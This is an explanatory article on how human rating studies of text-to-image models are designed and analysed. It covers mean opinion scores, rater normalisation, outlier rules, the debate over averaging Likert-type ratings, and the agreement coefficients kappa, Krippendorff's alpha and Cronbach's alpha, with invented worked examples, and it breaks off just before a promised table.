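# Human rating studies of generated images: Likert scales, agreement between raters and mean opinion scores

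## What a human rating study of generated images is

A human rating study of generated images is an experiment in which people judge the quality of pictures made by image generators. Most of these generators are text-to-image models, which turn a typed description (the prompt) into a picture. Researchers run such studies to find out which of several models is best, or whether a new version improves on the old one. Software can score images far more cheaply, but Otani, Togashi and colleagues (2023) argue in *Toward Verifiable and Reproducible Human Evaluation for Text-to-Image Generation* that the usual automatic measures match human perception too poorly to be used alone.

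Papers call the people who judge the images annotators, evaluators, subjects or observers; the term "rater" includes all of them. An item is what a rater judges, either a single image or, when the images illustrate a story, the whole sequence.

### One small study from start to finish

Suppose a team has built an image generator, Model A, and wants to know whether its pictures look more like real photographs than those of an older generator, Model B. The team and its numbers are invented, but the steps are the usual ones in a human rating study.

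The team first writes four prompts: a red bicycle leaning against a blue door, three cats asleep on a piano, a fish stall in the rain, and an astronaut reading a newspaper. The choice of prompts affects the result, since a model that generates good street scenes may generate poor images of cats. Television engineers face the same problem when they choose test pictures. The International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the United Nations agency that sets standards for telephony and broadcasting, first issued its advice on picture-rating tests in 1974. Its 2023 edition, *Methodologies for the subjective assessment of the quality of television images*, recommends material that is "critical but not unduly so", meaning hard enough to expose faults but ordinary enough to appear in a normal broadcast. Where results depend on the content of the picture, it sets a minimum of four test items, half definitely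 hard and half moderately hard.

Each model then generates one image per prompt, which gives eight images. The team keeps the first result each time. If it picked the best of ten attempts for Model A, the study would partly measure the team's skill at choosing good images. Otani and colleagues also did not screen the images in their comparison of four models.

The team recruits five raters who had no part in building either model. ITU also excludes anyone directly involved in developing the system under test, and it asks for at least 15 observers unless the chosen method sets a different number. Smaller studies, like this one, should be labeled "informal". Published studies often recruit many more raters through crowdsourcing sites such as Amazon Mechanical Turk, where strangers do small tasks for pay. For one set of 1,000 prompts, Otani and colleagues had 148 raters complete 15,000 rating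 tasks in 30 hours.

The team now hides which model made each image by removing file names and watermarks and showing all the pictures at the same size, because a rater who knows that the hosts built Model A may score it more generously. It also shuffles the eight images separately for each rater. Raters tire, and a mediocre picture looks better right after a dreadful one, so in a fixed order these effects would fall on the same images every time. In an earlier edition of its television advice, *Method for the subjective assessment of the quality of television pictures* (1992), the ITU prefers a different random order for each observer when pictures appear one at a time.

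Raters first read instructions and practise. The ITU recommends using practice pictures that differ from the test pictures and opening with about five presentations whose scores the experimenter discards. It limits a session to half an hour. Under the 1992 edition, the instructions must also not imply that the worst picture in the session deserves the lowest grade. Each test image then appears by itself under the question "How much does this look like a real photograph?", with five answers from 1 ("not at all") to 5 ("exactly"). Raters do not see each other's answers.

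The team averages the five ratings of each image, then averages the four image scores for each model. The result is a mean opinion score, or MOS. Otani and colleagues average in the same order.

| Prompt | Model A | Model B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Red bicycle, blue door | 4.0 | 3.4 |
| Three cats on a piano | 3.2 | 3.6 |
| Fish stall in the rain | 3.8 | 3.0 |
| Astronaut with newspaper | 3.4 | 2.8 |
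| Mean opinion score | 3.6 | 3.2 |

The team also checks the raters by looking for anyone who gave every image a 3 or finished in half a minute, and by measuring how closely the five agree. It can also show a few images twice to see whether each rater grades them consistently. In one of its 1992 procedures, the ITU told experimenters to delete both grades when an observer graded the same picture two or more points apart in one session.

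Finally, the team compares the models and finds model A ahead by 0.4. But model A scored lower on the cats, and the scores would have been 3.6 and 3.5 if the team had stopped after the first two prompts. ITU therefore requires every mean to come with a 95% confidence interval, a range that shows how far the mean might be from the one a very large panel would give.

### The criteria

The invented team asked about only one quality. Most studies ask about two or more, and a model can do well on one and badly on another.

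Fidelity is how much a generated image looks like a real photograph. Prompt alignment is how well the image matches the text. If the prompt asks for three cats on a piano, a flawless photorealistic image of two cats on a piano has high fidelity but middling alignment. Otani and colleagues consider these two criteria enough to cover the essentials of text-to-image quality. That is reasonable for prompts that describe photographs, but it fits less well when the prompt asks for a watercolour, because a perfect result would not look like a photograph.

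Aesthetic quality, how pleasing the picture is to look at, covers some of that gap. It is separate from the other two because a dull snapshot can still look realistic and match the prompt. People also differ more in taste than in how they count the objects in an image, so raters are likely to agree less on aesthetic quality.

Illustrated stories need further criteria because each item is a sequence of images. Character consistency is whether a character stays recognisably the same from one image to the next, with the same face, hair and (unless the plot changes them) clothes. Images that are excellent individually can still be inconsistent, for example if the heroine looks ten years older in the third image than in the second. Story relevance is how well the images illustrate the story. It resembles prompt alignment, but the rater has to judge each picture against the story so far, because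 a sentence such as "She opened it again" makes sense only to someone who has read the sentences before it.

### Response formats

In absolute rating, which the invented study uses, the rater scores one item by itself. In ranking, the rater sees several items together and puts them in order. In pairwise choice, the rater sees two items and picks the better one. Pairs can also be graded, as in the ITU's 1992 television recommendation, which has a seven-step comparison scale from "much worse" (−3) through "the same" (0) to "much better" (+3).

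The formats require different amounts of work from raters. With four models, each prompt requires four absolute ratings, one ranking of four images, or six pairwise choices if the rater sees every pair. When there are too many pairs, the ITU allows experimenters to divide them among raters or use only a sample. It also recommends that, when the two pictures appear one after the other, each should come first equally often.

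Otani and colleagues chose to have raters score each image on an absolute scale because comparing images gives only their relative standing. An image can win a comparison because it is good or because its rival is weak, and results from studies that use different rivals can't be compared directly. A shared baseline soon becomes outdated because image models improve so quickly. Otani and colleagues accept that absolute rating is usually harder for raters than comparison and tends to give noisier answers, so the question and each answer option need careful wording.

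Absolute ratings depend on what else is in the session. A rater who has just seen twenty poor images will mark an average one generously. For this reason, the ITU's guidance on television picture quality calls it inappropriate to read the scores from most of its methods in absolute terms, and it advises experimenters to include the extremes of quality in each session to steady the scale. So a 3.6 from one study and a 3.4 from another do not establish which model is better, even if both studies used the same five options. Absolute rating still has an advantage over asking raters to choose between images, because it can reveal that all the models are bad.

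### Likert's scale and the single question

Papers commonly call the five-point question a "Likert scale", but the scale that the American psychologist Rensis Likert published in 1932 was a whole set of statements. He designed it to measure people's attitudes on subjects such as international relations. Each person chose one of five responses to each statement, from strong approval to strong disapproval. Likert scored the responses 1 to 5 and added them up to get the person's score.

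A fidelity scale on Likert's plan would have several statements for each image: "The light falls as it would in a real place", "The objects have believable shapes", "A camera could have taken this", and, scored in reverse, "Some parts look smeared". The rater would respond to each from 1 to 5, so the image's score from that rater would run from 4 to 20. A badly worded statement has a limited effect on this score because the other three dilute it. Researchers can also check whether responses to the four statements rise and fall together, usually with Cronbach's alpha. A single question doesn't allow this check, and a flaw in its wording affects the result directly.

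Likert summed a person's answers to several statements to score that person, whereas a mean opinion score averages different people's ratings to score a picture or a model. "Likert-type scale" is the more precise name for a single question with ordered options, usually five.

### Where the mean opinion score came from

Image researchers took the mean opinion score from telephone and television engineering. Engineers could measure the noise on a telephone line, but they also needed to know how much noise callers would put up with. In roughly the ten years before 1976, Bell Laboratories, the research arm of the American telephone system, had several hundred volunteers take part in several thousand test calls with varying amounts of loss, noise and echo. Some of these were ordinary business calls by the laboratory's own staff. According to *Models for the Subjective Effects of Loss, Noise, and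 Talker Echo* (1976), callers rated the connection at the end of each call as excellent, good, fair, poor or unsatisfactory. The company's planners used models built on those ratings to study changes to the network.

By the late 1980s the fifth label was "Bad". ITU's *Telephone Transmission Quality* (1989) describes a test method for digital telephone equipment in which the labels Excellent, Good, Fair, Poor and Bad are scored from 5 down to 1, and the scores are averaged over listeners. The method specifies about 40 listeners, and at least 30, drawn at random from telephone customers. The general telephone standard is ITU's *Methods for subjective determination of transmission quality* (1996), known to engineers as P.800, which remains in force.

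The 1992 edition of BT.500, ITU's recommendation on rating television pictures, lists the same five quality labels. It also has a second scale for damage to a picture, from "imperceptible" to "very annoying". For video, ITU published P.910, *Subjective video quality assessment methods for multimedia applications*. The 2023 edition, which ITU has since superseded, includes pair comparison and absolute category rating, in which viewers see each item once, on its own, and choose one of the five labels. ITU's *Mean opinion score (MOS) terminology* extended the term "mean opinion score" from sound to video and audiovisual quality.

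Otani and colleagues describe their fidelity question as a mean opinion score test for visual quality, and their alignment question as something similar. The scores are calculated in much the same way, but the test conditions are rather different. The ITU recommends testing observers' eyesight and colour vision, using dim light and a set viewing distance in the laboratory, and reporting the make and size of the screen, since there is some evidence that size affects the scores. A crowdsourced rater may be using a phone in a bright room.

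A more fundamental difference is that telephone and television engineers normally have the original signal, so ratings show how much of its quality was preserved in transmission. A generated image has no original, and thousands of different pictures would satisfy a prompt such as "a fish stall in the rain", so raters must supply their own standard of comparison.

### Agreement, reliability and validity

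Model A scored 3.6 and Model B 3.2. How much to trust that result depends on three things, and evidence about one does not settle the others.

Agreement is the degree to which raters give the same score to the same item. The bicycle image would average 4.0 if all five raters chose 4. It would also average 4.0 if two chose 5, two chose 4 and one chose 2, but the raters would agree less. Fleiss's kappa and Krippendorff's alpha are the usual measures of agreement, and both correct for the matches expected by chance.

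Reliability is the degree to which the scores separate items consistently, and would do so again with other raters. It can be high even when agreement is low. If one rater gives three images 2, 3 and 4, and a more lenient rater gives them 3, 4 and 5, the two never give an image the same score, but both separate the images in the same way. Agreement can also be perfect when the scores don't separate the images at all, as when every rater gives every image a 4.

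The results of a repeated study could differ for reasons beyond the raters. A second team would recruit other people and might also write other prompts. Even with the same prompts, each model would produce different pictures, because image generators normally start from random noise. Experienced laboratories do not always reproduce one another's scores either. ITU notes a study that found systematic differences between testing laboratories, and suggests that panels may differ in skill, though it says nobody has yet confirmed this.

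Validity is whether the score measures what the researchers say it measures. The five raters might agree closely, and five new ones might give the same scores, while all ten were judging sharpness instead of realism. The scores would still look sensible, because sharpness and realism often go together. Or the team may have shown the images too small for anyone to see the bicycle's missing spokes. Adding more raters would make the scores more precise but would not fix either problem. To detect such problems, the researchers need something outside the ratings to check them against, such as real photographs mixed in with the generated images, which should get the highest fidelity scores. Otani and colleagues included real photographs, and their raters scored them above the output of all four models.

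## How ratings become a mean opinion score

### The plain average

The invented study first averaged the ratings of each image, then averaged the image scores of each model. Averaging in two steps matters when some images have more ratings than others. Suppose ten people had rated the bicycle, Model A's best picture, and only five had rated each of the others. The average of all 25 ratings would be 3.68 instead of 3.6, because the bicycle would count twice as much as each other picture.

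The ITU's 2023 guidance on television pictures also starts from a plain mean for each picture. It cautions that when a whole system is scored on few pictures, the spread of the scores reflects differences between the pictures more than differences between the viewers. Model A's images ranged from 3.2 to 4.0, and with a hundred more raters its 3.6 would still come from only four images.

### Strict and lenient raters

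The plain average counts a 4 the same whoever gives it, though some people hardly ever go above 3 and others hardly ever go below 4. If everyone rates every image, a strict rater lowers all the scores equally and does little harm. If raters see different images, an image rated mostly by strict raters gets an unfairly low score. Raters also differ in how much of the scale they use, and someone who uses all of it has more influence on the ranking than someone who stays between 4 and 5.

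Several teams that build image-quality datasets, which are large collections of pictures with human scores attached, correct for this with z-scores. A z-score expresses a rating as a distance from that rater's own average. The unit is the rater's standard deviation, which measures how widely the rater's scores spread. The calculation for one image is:

- z = (rating − rater's mean) ÷ rater's standard deviation
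- rescaled score = 100 × (z + 3) ÷ 6
- mean opinion score = average of the rescaled scores over all raters

The rescaling turns a z-score of −3 into 0, a z-score of 0 into 50 and a z-score of +3 into 100.

Suppose two people rate the same five pictures on a slider from 0 to 5. The strict rater's scores have a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 1, and the lenient rater's have a mean of 4.5 and a standard deviation of 0.5.

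| Picture | Strict rater | Lenient rater | Plain average | Strict z | Lenient z | Score out of 100 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Lighthouse | 1 | 4 | 2.5 | −1 | −1 | 33.3 |
| Market | 3 | 5 | 4.0 | +1 | +1 | 66.7 |
| Tram | 2 | 4.5 | 3.25 | 0 | 0 | 50 |
| Owl | 1 | 5 | 3.0 | −1 | +1 | 50 |
| Kitchen | 3 | 4 | 3.5 | +1 | −1 | 50 |

The strict rater scores the kitchen two points above the owl, and the lenient rater scores the owl one point above the kitchen, so the plain average puts the kitchen half a point ahead. Z-scores give the two opinions equal weight, and the pictures tie.

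After this rescaling, the scores no longer show how good the images are in absolute terms. Each rater's z-scores average zero, so each rater's rescaled scores average 50. If the strict rater had scored every image two points higher, the z-scores would be the same. An image that is average for its dataset therefore scores near 50 whether the dataset is excellent or terrible, and an image that scores 60 in one dataset may be worse than one that scores 45 in another. A score of 100 means that raters put the image, on average, three standard deviations above their own mean score, not that they considered it perfect.

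Three datasets of AI-generated images use this method, and Xiongkuo Min and Guangtao Zhai of Shanghai Jiao Tong University co-wrote the papers on all three. In *A Perceptual Quality Assessment Exploration for AIGC Images* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2023), 22 graduate students gave 1,080 images one overall score each. In *AIGCIQA2023* (Wang, Duan and colleagues, 2023), 28 graduate students rated 2,400 images for quality, authenticity and match to the prompt, from 0 to 5 in steps of 0.01. In *AGHI-QA* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2025), 23 people rated 4,000 generated images of humans for perceptual quality and match to the prompt. The method seems to pass from paper to paper, since *AGHI-QA* calls the rated items "videos" when it explains the formula, though its dataset contains only still images.

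Comparisons between models inside one of these datasets are still sound, because the same normalisation applies to every model, but comparisons between criteria are less reliable. Li and colleagues report that their images scored higher for match to the prompt than for perceptual quality, and conclude that models follow descriptions of people better than they draw believable bodies. That may well be true, but if the team normalised each criterion separately, both would average about 50 whatever the raters thought. The averages could differ noticeably only if the team calculated each rater's mean and spread over both criteria together, and the printed formulas do not show which method the team used.

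Z-scoring also raises the scores of a rater who happened to see only poor pictures, even though that rater's low average is accurate. *Speech MOS multi-task learning and rater bias correction* (2022) avoids this by comparing each rater with the other people who rated the same recordings. If a rater's scores are on average half a point below theirs, the method adds half a point to each. The corrected scores stay on the original scale, so they still show whether the recordings were good.

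### Rejecting outlying raters

Neither correction helps much with a rater who clicks at random. The ITU has a rule for rejecting such raters. For each picture, the experimenter calculates the mean, standard deviation and kurtosis of the scores. Kurtosis measures how much of the spread comes from a few extreme values, and a bell-shaped distribution has a kurtosis of 3. If the kurtosis is between 2 and 4, any score at least two standard deviations from the mean counts against the rater who gave it. Otherwise the limit is √20, or about 4.5, standard deviations.

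The experimenter then removes a rater who meets both of these conditions:

- More than 5% of the rater's scores were beyond the limit.
- The too-high and too-low scores roughly balance, so that the difference between the two counts is less than 30% of their total.

Suppose a rater scores 200 pictures and 24 of the scores fall outside the limits, 14 too high and 10 too low. Those 24 are 12% of the scores, and the difference between 14 and 10 is about 17% of 24, so the rater is excluded. A rater with 24 scores that are too high and none too low is kept, because that person is consistently generous rather than erratic.

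The rule screens out less than it appears to. If 14 raters give a picture a 4 and one gives it a 1, the 1 is 3.6 standard deviations below the mean. But it also raises the kurtosis to about 13, so the wider limit of √20 standard deviations applies and the score passes. With 21 raters or fewer, no score can reach that limit, because a score among N raters can be at most (N − 1)/√N standard deviations from the mean. Yet the ITU recommends the procedure only for small panels of non-experts, for example fewer than 20 people. In a panel of that size, a score can count against a rater only on pictures where the other raters' scores already differ somewhat.

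Li and colleagues applied a simpler version, following the ITU's 2019 edition. Their rule was to remove any rater with more than 5% of scores beyond the limits on either criterion, and they do not mention the balance condition, which protects raters who are merely generous or harsh. They removed nobody and discarded about 2% of individual ratings. Wang and colleagues also rejected 2% of scores. These figures are weak evidence that the raters were careful. In a perfect bell curve, about 4.6% of values are more than two standard deviations from the mean, so ordinary scatter could easily account for a loss of 2%.

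The ITU's 2023 edition also has a method called "soft rejection" for crowdsourced tests and others with less control over conditions. It starts from the plain mean score of each picture, then estimates each rater's bias, which is how far their scores are above or below those means on average, and their inconsistency, which is how much their scores still scatter once the bias is removed. It then subtracts the biases, recalculates the picture scores with less weight for inconsistent raters, and repeats these steps until the scores settle. The weight is one over the square of the inconsistency, so a rater whose scores scatter twice as widely as another's has a quarter of the influence. The method needs no cutoff for careless raters, and the scores stay on the original scale.

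### Whether ordered categories have an average

All of these calculations treat the step from 1 to 2 as equal to the step from 4 to 5. But the raters chose between ordered descriptions, which may not be evenly spaced. An image might have to improve much more to move from 1 ("not at all" like a photograph) to 2 than from 4 to 5.

Jamieson (2004), in *Likert Scales*, a commentary for medical education researchers, argued that means and standard deviations are inappropriate for Likert data. Jamieson cited an earlier paper's point that the average of "fair" and "good" is not "fair-and-a-half", and recommended reporting the median or the percentage of people who chose each option. To compare groups, Jamieson recommended tests that use only the order of the responses, such as the Mann-Whitney test.

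By contrast, Norman (2010) argued in *Likert scales, levels of measurement and the “laws” of statistics* that studies since the 1930s have consistently found the usual methods, such as analysis of variance and regression, to be robust with small samples, data that are not bell-shaped and scores from Likert scales. Norman concluded that researchers can therefore use these methods without fear of getting the wrong answer.

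Robustness, however, is about whether a test compares two means correctly. It leaves open whether the means describe what the researcher cares about. Here are 100 invented ratings for each of two image generators:

| | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | Mean |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Model C | 0 | 20 | 60 | 20 | 0 | 3.0 |
| Model D | 45 | 5 | 0 | 5 | 45 | 3.0 |

Model C's ratings are mostly middling, while Model D's are mostly very high or very low. If the ratings vary because the pictures vary, a designer who generates four pictures and keeps the best should choose D, since the chance of getting at least one that rates 4 or 5 is about 94%, against 59% for C. A website that publishes every picture unchecked should choose C. The table is also consistent with half the raters giving every picture from D a very high rating and the rest giving it a very low one, in which case generating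 more pictures would not help. Distinguishing these cases requires the ratings for each image, and is one use of the agreement coefficients.

The median, which Jamieson recommends, doesn't distinguish the two models because it is 3 for both, and a Mann-Whitney test would find no difference either. The percentage of ratings at each score does show the difference. It is also the easiest fix, since any team that can calculate a mean already has the data for it.

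Liddell and Kruschke (2018), in *Analyzing ordinal data with metric models*, showed a more serious problem with the mean, which is that it can put two groups in the wrong order. They also showed that analysing ordinal data as ordinary numbers can produce an effect where none exists or hide a real one. They looked at every article in three psychology journals that mentioned the word "Likert", and all those with ordinal data had analysed it this way. Averaging several questions together does not solve these problems.

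Their alternative is the ordered-probit model, a form of ordinal regression. It assumes that raters' impressions of quality vary along a continuous scale in a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ. Four cut-points, τ₁ to τ₄, divide that scale into the five options. A rating of 3 means that the impression fell between τ₂ and τ₃, so its probability is

P(rating = 3) = Φ((τ₃ − μ)/σ) − Φ((τ₂ − μ)/σ)

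where Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve below x. The software estimates the cut-points from the data, so they need not be evenly spaced.

Under the same model, the average rating is 1 plus the sum of Φ((μ − τ)/σ) over the four cut-points τ. If two image generators have the same σ, the one with the higher μ always has the higher average, so the plain mean ranks them correctly however unevenly the options are spaced. If σ differs, the ranking can be wrong. For example, with cut-points at 1.5, 2.5, 3.5 and 4.5, a generator with μ = 4.6 and σ = 0.5 gets an average rating of about 4.6, while one with μ = 5.0 and σ = 2 gets only about 4.2. The second generator's average is lower because its best images cannot score above 5, while its worst can score as low as 1.

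Kruschke's blog post *Which movie (treatment, group) is better?* (2018) gives a real example in which a t test and an ordered-probit model gave opposite results about which of two films had better star ratings. One reader found the ordered-probit result counterintuitive because moving from one film to the other in effect turned some one-star ratings into four-star ratings, yet the model's estimate of the underlying mean went down. Kruschke replied that the underlying mean is not the only guide to a film's quality, that the spread is informative too, and that people who leave film ratings are not a random sample.

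The reader's objection also applies to image generators. Someone who can't tolerate failures has good reason to prefer the steady generator, whatever its underlying mean. So "inversion" is too strong a word if it implies that choosing a model by its plain average is simply a mistake. The advantage of ordinal regression is that it estimates typical quality and spread separately, while the plain average mixes them.

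A more practical argument for the ordinal model is that it may need fewer ratings. Howcroft and Rieser (2021), in *What happens if you treat ordinal ratings as interval data?*, fitted ordered-probit models to six sets of ratings of machine-written text. They used the results to simulate 100 experiments for each combination of design choices, with each experiment comparing two systems. They analysed every experiment with both an ordinal model and a linear model, which treats ratings as plain numbers. The ordinal model was always more likely to detect a true difference, and with 50 texts it did about as well as the linear model with 100.

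Those simulations favour the ordinal model because an ordinal model generated the data. *Power Properties of Ordinal Regression Models for Likert Type Data* has the same weakness, a limitation noted in its abstract, but one of its comparisons is relevant to the older dispute. With small samples of five-point ratings, the t test detected more true differences than the Wilcoxon test (equivalent to the Mann-Whitney test for two groups), which supports Norman over Jamieson on the choice of test. Syiem and Velloso (2026), in *Better Assumptions, Stronger Conclusions*, still find little consensus among researchers in human-computer interaction on how to analyse such data.

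For image studies, the plain mean is a reasonable summary when the models have similar spreads and their ratings stay away from the ends of the scale. As generators improve, it gets harder to keep ratings away from the top end. The ITU warns that viewers tend to avoid the extreme options, especially for high quality, and that averages near the ends of the scale may be biased. Sliders do not solve this, because even with steps of 0.01, the distance from 1 to 2 may not represent the same change in quality as the distance from 4 to 5. Z-scores also assume these distances are equal, since calculating them involves subtracting and dividing ratings.

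### The effect of the other images in the test

Four laboratories in different countries have tested how the other pictures in a session affect the ratings of television pictures. They placed the same test pictures in one series of mostly slightly damaged pictures and another of mostly badly damaged ones. According to the ITU, a picture can be rated lower among slightly damaged pictures and higher among badly damaged ones. The effect was strongest when viewers graded the damage to a picture. It did not appear when viewers rated both an original and its processed version and the experimenter took the difference, presumably because the other pictures shift both ratings together. Generated images have no original, so researchers can't apply this method to them directly.

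Speech researchers have measured the effect on a larger scale. In *Investigating Range-Equalizing Bias in Mean Opinion Score Ratings of Synthesized Speech*, Cooper and Yamagishi (2023) started from an earlier listening test of 187 sources of speech, mostly synthesis systems of varying age and quality but also some natural voices. They had new listeners rate roughly the best half of these sources, then did the same with the best 46, 23 and 11. Every test used recordings from the same collection and five options from "very bad" to "very good".

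In the original test, no recording from the top 11 systems had received a 1. When listeners heard only those 11, they gave many 1s, although five of the 11 were natural human speech. The score of the lowest-placed system fell by 1.28 points. Cooper and Yamagishi attribute this to range-equalizing bias, the tendency to use the whole scale whatever the quality of the samples. The change of listeners may also explain part of the fall. A system can also enter the top group partly by luck and then score lower in a second test, and Cooper and Yamagishi suspect that the original ranking of this system was unreliable.

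Narrowing the range also made similar systems easier to separate. In the original test, only 2 of the 55 pairs among the top 11 systems showed a statistically significant difference. When those 11 were tested alone, 25 pairs did. The order also changed a good deal, with a rank correlation of only 0.31 between the two tests (1 would mean an identical order). The pairs that had differed significantly in the original test kept their order, so the changes were among systems that it had not clearly separated. Cooper and Yamagishi therefore advise researchers who want to separate similar systems to keep the range of quality small, and to accept that the worst system will get low scores even if it is fairly good.

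A wide range has the opposite effect. Cooper and Yamagishi describe an earlier study in which listeners rated three systems from a 2013 speech-synthesis contest again, this time alongside four modern ones. The old systems kept their order, but each scored a full point lower, and the difference between two of them was no longer significant.

Anchoring, the ITU's term for adding fixed examples of very good and very bad quality, only partly stabilizes the scale. Cooper and Yamagishi cite an experiment in which the anchors stayed the same but the scores still changed with the number of better or worse samples in the test.

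However, listeners kept some sense of absolute quality. Even when they heard only good systems, they chose high scores more often than low ones. Z-scores would remove this information from datasets of generated images. A rater who gives mostly 4s and 5s to a set of excellent pictures ends up with an average of 50, like every other rater.

Cooper and Yamagishi's last example is Tacotron 2, a speech system published in 2018 with a score of 4.53, close to that of natural speech. It scored 4.20 in a 2020 study and 3.01 in a 2022 study. The listeners, sentences and set-ups differed, so the scores are not strictly comparable, but one would expect such a fall if competing systems improved while Tacotron 2 stayed the same. An image generator that scored 4.2 among its contemporaries could likewise score 3 in a later paper even if its pictures were no worse.

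## Fleiss's kappa, Krippendorff's alpha and Cronbach's alpha

A mean opinion score does not show how much the raters differed, so researchers often report a coefficient with it, usually Fleiss's kappa, Krippendorff's alpha or Cronbach's alpha. The three can give very different values for the same ratings.

Suppose three raters score four generated images for fidelity on a five-point scale:

| Image | Rater 1 | Rater 2 | Rater 3 | Total |
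| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Harbour | 1 | 2 | 1 | 4 |
| Greenhouse | 2 | 3 | 2 | 7 |
| Chess game | 3 | 4 | 3 | 10 |
| Snowstorm | 4 | 5 | 4 | 13 |

Rater 2 scores every image one point higher than the other two raters do, and all three put the images in the same order. For these twelve ratings, Fleiss's kappa is 0.14, Krippendorff's alpha in its interval form is 0.79, and Cronbach's alpha is 1.00.

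### Fleiss's kappa

Raters who choose scores at random will sometimes match by luck. Kappa corrects for this by comparing the agreement between raters with the agreement that chance would produce:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa equals 1 when the raters always match, 0 when they match as often as chance would predict, and less than 0 when they match less often than that. The original statistic worked for one fixed pair of raters. In 1971 the biostatistician Joseph Fleiss extended it to larger groups. His method, published in *Measuring nominal scale agreement among many raters*, requires the same number of ratings for every item, but different people can rate different items. That suits crowdsourcing, where the three people who rate one image may not be the three who rate the next.

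The calculation has four steps:

1. For each image, find the share of rater pairs that match. If n raters score the image and n₁ of them choose 1, n₂ choose 2 and so on, the share is the sum of nⱼ(nⱼ − 1) over all the scores j, divided by n(n − 1).
2. Average these shares over the images to get the observed agreement.
3. Find the proportion of all ratings that fall on each score, square the proportions and add them up. This is the chance agreement.
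4. Put both numbers into the formula for κ.

For the harbour, raters 1 and 3 match and the other two pairs don't, so the share of matching pairs is 1/3. The share is the same for the other images, so the observed agreement is 0.333. The twelve ratings are two 1s, three 2s, three 3s, three 4s and one 5. The squared proportions are 4/144, 9/144, 9/144, 9/144 and 1/144, which sum to 0.222. Kappa is (0.333 − 0.222) ÷ (1 − 0.222) = 0.14.

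The result is low because Fleiss designed the coefficient for a nominal scale, a set of unordered categories such as "cat", "dog" and "horse". On such a scale, a 4 and a 5 differ as much as a 1 and a 5. If rater 2 had scored the images 4, 5, 2 and 3 instead of 2, 3, 4 and 5, the two worst images would have scored higher than the two best. Kappa would still be 0.14, because rater 2 would still never match the others and the pool of twelve ratings would be unchanged.

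### Krippendorff's alpha

Krippendorff's alpha can give partial credit for near misses. It came out of content analysis, in which researchers classify passages of text or broadcast material. Krippendorff (2011), in *Computing Krippendorff's Alpha-Reliability*, defines it as

α = 1 − Dₒ ÷ Dₑ

where Dₒ is the average disagreement between ratings of the same item and Dₑ is the average disagreement expected by chance. The researcher chooses how to measure disagreement. On an interval scale, where the steps between scores are equal, it is the squared difference, so a 4 and a 5 disagree by 1 and a 1 and a 5 disagree by 16.

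For the harbour, the three pairs of raters differ by 1, 0 and 1, so the average squared difference is 2/3. The other images give the same figure, so Dₒ is 0.667. Dₑ is the average squared difference over all 66 pairs of the twelve ratings, regardless of which image they belong to. The squared differences add up to 212, so Dₑ is 3.21. Alpha is 1 − 0.667 ÷ 3.21 = 0.79. With rater 2's scrambled scores, Dₒ would rise to 3.33 and alpha would fall to −0.04.

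The nominal form of Krippendorff's alpha, in which two ratings either match or don't, is 0.21 on the twelve ratings. This differs from Fleiss's kappa of 0.14 only because Krippendorff's chance calculation never pairs a rating with itself, and with 1,200 ratings in the same proportions the gap would be less than 0.001. So most of the difference between 0.14 and 0.79 comes from giving credit for near misses.

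The interval form assumes equal steps between scores, an assumption Jamieson also objected to in the mean. Researchers who want to avoid it can use the ordinal form, in which the distance between two scores depends on how many ratings lie between them. On the twelve ratings, the ordinal form gives 0.81.

Krippendorff's alpha also works when some ratings are missing. If an item has m ratings, each pair of them gets a weight of 1/(m − 1), so that every rating counts once however many the item has. An item with only one rating is left out because there is nothing to compare it with. Krippendorff's worked example has four observers and twelve items, with 7 of the 48 possible ratings missing. Alpha is 0.743 in the nominal form, 0.815 in the ordinal form and 0.849 in the interval form.

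In that example, the four observers gave one item a 1, a 2, a 3 and a 4. That item accounts for about 77% of the squared disagreement, and without it the interval alpha would be 0.96. In an image study, such a result would be a reason to look at the picture before blaming the raters. The prompt may have been ambiguous, or one half of the image may have been excellent and the other broken.

### Cronbach's alpha

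The American psychologist Lee Cronbach was working on a different problem. A test contains only some of the questions that its author could have asked, so psychologists wanted to know how well its scores would match those from another set of similar questions. They rarely had the chance to test people twice. Instead they scored the test in two halves and compared the results, but different ways of splitting the test gave different answers. Cronbach (1951), in *Coefficient Alpha and the Internal Structure of Tests*, showed that the following formula gives the average over all possible splits:

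α = k/(k − 1) × (1 − ΣVᵢ ÷ Vₜ)

Here k is the number of questions, ΣVᵢ is the sum of the variances of the individual questions, and Vₜ is the variance of the total score. Variance is the square of the standard deviation.

The proof that alpha is the average of all the split-half coefficients starts from the variance of a total, Vₜ = ΣVᵢ + 2C, where C is the sum of the covariances, which measure how far each pair of questions rises and falls together. For any one split, the split-half coefficient that Cronbach used is 4 ÷ Vₜ times the sum of the covariances between questions in opposite halves. Each pair of questions falls in opposite halves in k/(2(k − 1)) of the splits, so the average coefficient is 4 × k/(2(k − 1)) × C ÷ Vₜ, which simplifies to k/(k − 1) × 2C ÷ Vₜ. Since 2C = Vₜ − ΣVᵢ, this is alpha. Cortina (1993) points out that the older Spearman-Brown split-half formula gives the same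 average only if all the questions have equal standard deviations.

When image researchers use Cronbach's alpha, they often treat raters as the test questions and images as the people taking the test. Cronbach planned a separate coefficient for the "like-mindedness of persons", but the arithmetic is the same. In the twelve ratings, each rater's scores have a variance of 1.67, and the three variances add up to 5. The four images' total scores have a variance of 15. Alpha is therefore 3/2 × (1 − 5/15) = 1.00. Rater 2's extra point doesn't affect alpha, because adding a constant to a set of scores doesn't change its variance or its covariances.

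### Which coefficient fits which question

Fleiss's kappa suits questions whose answers have no order. If raters are asked whether an image's main fault is a distorted body, garbled text or a missing object, every disagreement counts equally. On a five-point quality scale, kappa mostly measures how often raters pick the same number, which researchers rarely need to know.

Krippendorff's interval or ordinal alpha shows whether one rater's score could roughly replace another's. This matters to a team that wants to delete every image scoring below 3, because it would delete the greenhouse image if it used rater 1's score and keep it if it used rater 2's.

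Cronbach's alpha across raters shows whether the combined score would rank the images similarly if similar raters repeated the work. The value of 1.00 is appropriate for this purpose only if every rater scores every image, since otherwise rater 2's higher scores would favour the images that rater 2 scored. It does not mean "perfect agreement", because rater 2 never agrees with the others.

### How the number of scores raises Cronbach's alpha

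When the scores being combined have equal variances, Cronbach's alpha depends only on their number k and the average correlation r between them:

α = kr ÷ (1 + (k − 1)r)

This is the Spearman–Brown formula, which Spearman and Brown each published in 1910. Alpha rises with k because what the raters have in common adds up in the total, while their individual differences partly cancel out. The table shows how quickly alpha rises.

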